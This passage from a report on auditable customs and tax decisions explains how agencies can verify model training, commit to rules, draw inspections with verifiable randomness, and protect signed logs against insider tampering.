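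Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a developer who knows the test cases beforehand can choose training data that make the model pass. One such model had a certified accuracy of over 99% on the audit data but scored below 30% on new cases of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, since the model did perform well on the audit data. Six of the nine published methods that Luck and colleagues reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. A customs agency testing a contractor's model should therefore use inspection results that the contractor has never seen.

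Researchers have also tried methods less demanding than a full proof. One approach saves copies of the model throughout training so that an auditor can repeat selected steps. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if someone could construct a second convincing set of steps for the same model, nobody could tell which dataset was the real one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, make this harder by having the developer fix the random seed in advance. They also use a neural network's tendency to fit examples unusually well just after training on them, which helps show whether a record was part of training. Their checks caught all the attacks then known against the earlier approach. However, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol does not work when some of the data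 are unknown before training starts. An agency that retrains in separate batches could fix each batch first, but an agency whose model learns continuously from new inspections could not use the protocol.

Testing the finished model is less reliable than checking provenance records. Membership inference uses a model's answers to infer whether it was trained on a given record. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this method cannot provide sound proof for large models, because nobody can measure how often the test would wrongly identify a record as training data. They consider planted test records more promising. An agency could insert a few such records to check whether a contractor used its dataset, as long as they didn't distort scores.

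None of these methods can show that the labels are true. If an inspector falsely recorded "no fraud found" for 20 shipments, ZKBoost would correctly prove that the model was trained on those 20 results.

### Selection that an auditor can repeat

An honest model and rule set are of little use if an official can override them unseen. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose that agencies fix their decision rules before they see the cases, using a cryptographic commitment. This works like a sealed envelope. Outsiders cannot read the contents, and the agency cannot change them later without detection. A simple commitment is:

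C = H(P, r)

H is a hash, P contains the model and rules, and r is a long secret random number. If r were left out, an outsider could guess the contents. For example, if the only unknown were a threshold between 0.001 and 0.100, in steps of 0.001, they could hash all 100 possibilities and see which one matched.

A customs agency could use commitments as follows.

1. It publishes a commitment to its model, targeting rules and threshold, and another to a secret random number a.
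2. It closes a batch of declarations and publishes a hash of the list.
3. A public service then releases a new random number b. The software calculates the seed s = H(a, b).
4. For each declaration i, the software calculates uᵢ = H(s, i) ÷ 2²⁵⁶, which lies between 0 and 1. It selects the declaration if the score is at least 0.01 or if uᵢ is below 0.05.
5. An auditor later receives a, r, the rules and the declarations, checks them against the commitments, and repeats the calculation.

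Suppose this gives the following results:

| Declaration | Score | uᵢ | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5001 | 0.015 | 0.62 | Inspect because of the score |
| 5002 | 0.004 | 0.03 | Inspect at random |
| 5003 | 0.009 | 0.48 | Release |

If the agency released declaration 5002, the auditor would know that someone had departed from the procedure. The agency could also use the same seed to choose the inspector, which would make steering visible in individual cases.

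The agency must commit to its rules before it sees the cases. Kroll and colleagues describe a corrupt tax authority that picks its victims, guesses what their returns will contain and writes a policy to match those returns. Closing the list of cases before the random seed is generated similarly prevents an official from rearranging or renumbering cases to give a client a favourable draw.

Committing to a seed in advance would have closed the gap in the IRS's second draw for research audits, where officials had not recorded the seeds beforehand. But an official could still try several seeds before committing to one. If a client has ten shipments and the agency inspects 5% at random, each seed has a 60% chance of sparing all ten. With three seeds to choose from, the official has a 94% chance of finding one that does. The outside number b removes this choice because b does not yet exist when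 the agency commits to a.

The agency's own number, a, is still necessary because without it, a trader who knew b and the declaration number could calculate whether a random inspection was coming.

Insiders can also compromise random draws. Kroll and colleagues cite the conviction of an employee of a US lottery association who installed software on the computer that drew the winning numbers and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets. The US standards institute runs a public source of random numbers, called a beacon, but *A publicly verifiable protocol for random number generation* points out that an insider there could know the numbers in advance. An agency can combine several sources so that nobody can predict the seed if at least one source is honest. Each source should commit to its number before any source reveals one, because otherwise the last to reveal could choose its number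 to suit the result.

Kroll and colleagues apply these ideas to the lottery that awards 50,000 US immigrant visas a year. The State Department's software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. Under their design, the department would publish commitments to the software and applications, then use a seed that outsiders helped create.

Verifiable random selection can also be used for audits. NIST gives the example of choosing government officials for financial audits with a probability proportional to a private risk score. If three officials had scores of 1, 2 and 5, their chances of filling a single audit place would be 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%. *Achieving transparency in public decision making processes via verifiable Randomness* describes a working prototype that researchers built with Chile's main public audit agency, the Contraloría General.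 The prototype produces a package of evidence with each random selection and a program that checks the package.

### Keeping the criteria from traders

If a government auditor may see the rules, the agency can open its commitments to that auditor alone. This takes little computation, but traders have to trust the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need for that trust. In the design by Kroll and colleagues, the agency publishes separate commitments to the policy, the facts of a case and the decision, then proves that applying the policy to those facts gives that decision. A trader can check the proof without learning the threshold.

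Later work extends the idea to other secret procedures. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) describes a system in which the public can check that secret records follow secret rules and that nobody has back-dated them. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, judges, police and companies publish commitments to surveillance actions and prove that they behaved consistently, without alerting the people under investigation.

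An agency can apply a corrupt rule consistently. It could commit to a rule that exempts one importer, apply it to every declaration and produce valid proofs that it did so. Kroll and colleagues suggest also proving that a hidden policy has certain properties, such as not using a forbidden input. Customs could prove, for example, that no exemption covers fewer than 20 importers. But someone would still have to decide which properties to require, and a corrupt official could design an exemption that satisfied them, so an independent person also needs to read the rules.

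A company that files hundreds of declarations can also see which ones go to the red lane for inspection and gradually infer the selection criteria. Random inspections make the criteria harder to infer, but cryptography cannot prevent companies from inferring them or staff from leaking them.

### False results with valid signatures

A signature proves that someone used a particular key, usually the inspector's, but not that the result is true. The security agencies note in their guidance that content credentials, which are signed records of where a media file came from, similarly cannot show whether the content is "true".

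Blind re-inspection is the main remedy. Signed, time-stamped entries strengthen it because the first inspector cannot change the result after learning that a colleague will check it. Scales and scanners can also sign their readings, so that the log shows the measured weight beside an inspector's "no fraud found". This would fail if someone tampered with the scales. If the goods are gone and there is no outside evidence, it may be impossible to establish whether the inspector's result was correct.

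Signatures can also identify the wrong person if staff share keys. Storing each key on a personal card that requires a PIN makes this less likely, though an inspector can still lend the card to a colleague.

### Cases that never enter the log

Even a perfect log of selected cases contains no trace of a case that staff kept out of it, as they did with the withheld declarations at Toamasina. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in the visa lottery, where it is hard to prove that the list includes every real applicant and no invented ones. They point to methods from secure electronic voting.

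Letting people check that their own records are included may work less well in customs than in voting. A voter has a reason to complain if their vote is missing. An honest trader could likewise use a signed receipt to check that a declaration is on the list, but a smuggler's broker would want it to be missing. The agency therefore needs to compare its list with someone else's, such as the port's record of containers leaving through its gates. Comparing the lists in both directions would also expose shipments invented to give an importer a cleaner history.

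The comparison will miss a container that appears on neither list, perhaps because port staff are also involved. Tax agencies can similarly miss businesses that never register or file.

### Control of the keys and the log

Someone who controls both the signing keys and the only copy of the log can fabricate its entire history. The agency can reduce this risk by keeping each inspector's key out of administrators' reach and sending the log's latest hash to several independent institutions. These institutions should compare the hashes they receive, because a dishonest operator could show one version of the log to an auditor and another to a court.

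An administrator may still have time to alter a result before the next hash is sent. With one hash each evening, a false entry could replace a true one from that morning without causing a mismatch. Sending a hash every few minutes leaves less time for this. The institutions also need protected copies of the records, because a hash that proves someone changed a result cannot restore the original.

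Signatures must remain hard to forge for as long as the records matter, which can be many years for tax records. The 2025 guidance therefore recommends quantum-resistant signatures, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Old hashes held outside the agency add some protection, because a newly forged entry would not match them.

Permanent records can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. An agency can keep the data in a separate database and log only a commitment, which is a code computed from the data and a random number. Once the agency deletes a taxpayer's data and the matching random number, the remaining code reveals nothing about that person. But this gives an insider a way to destroy evidence under the pretext of protecting privacy. Requiring a second person's approval and logging each deletion would show who removed the record, though not what it contained.
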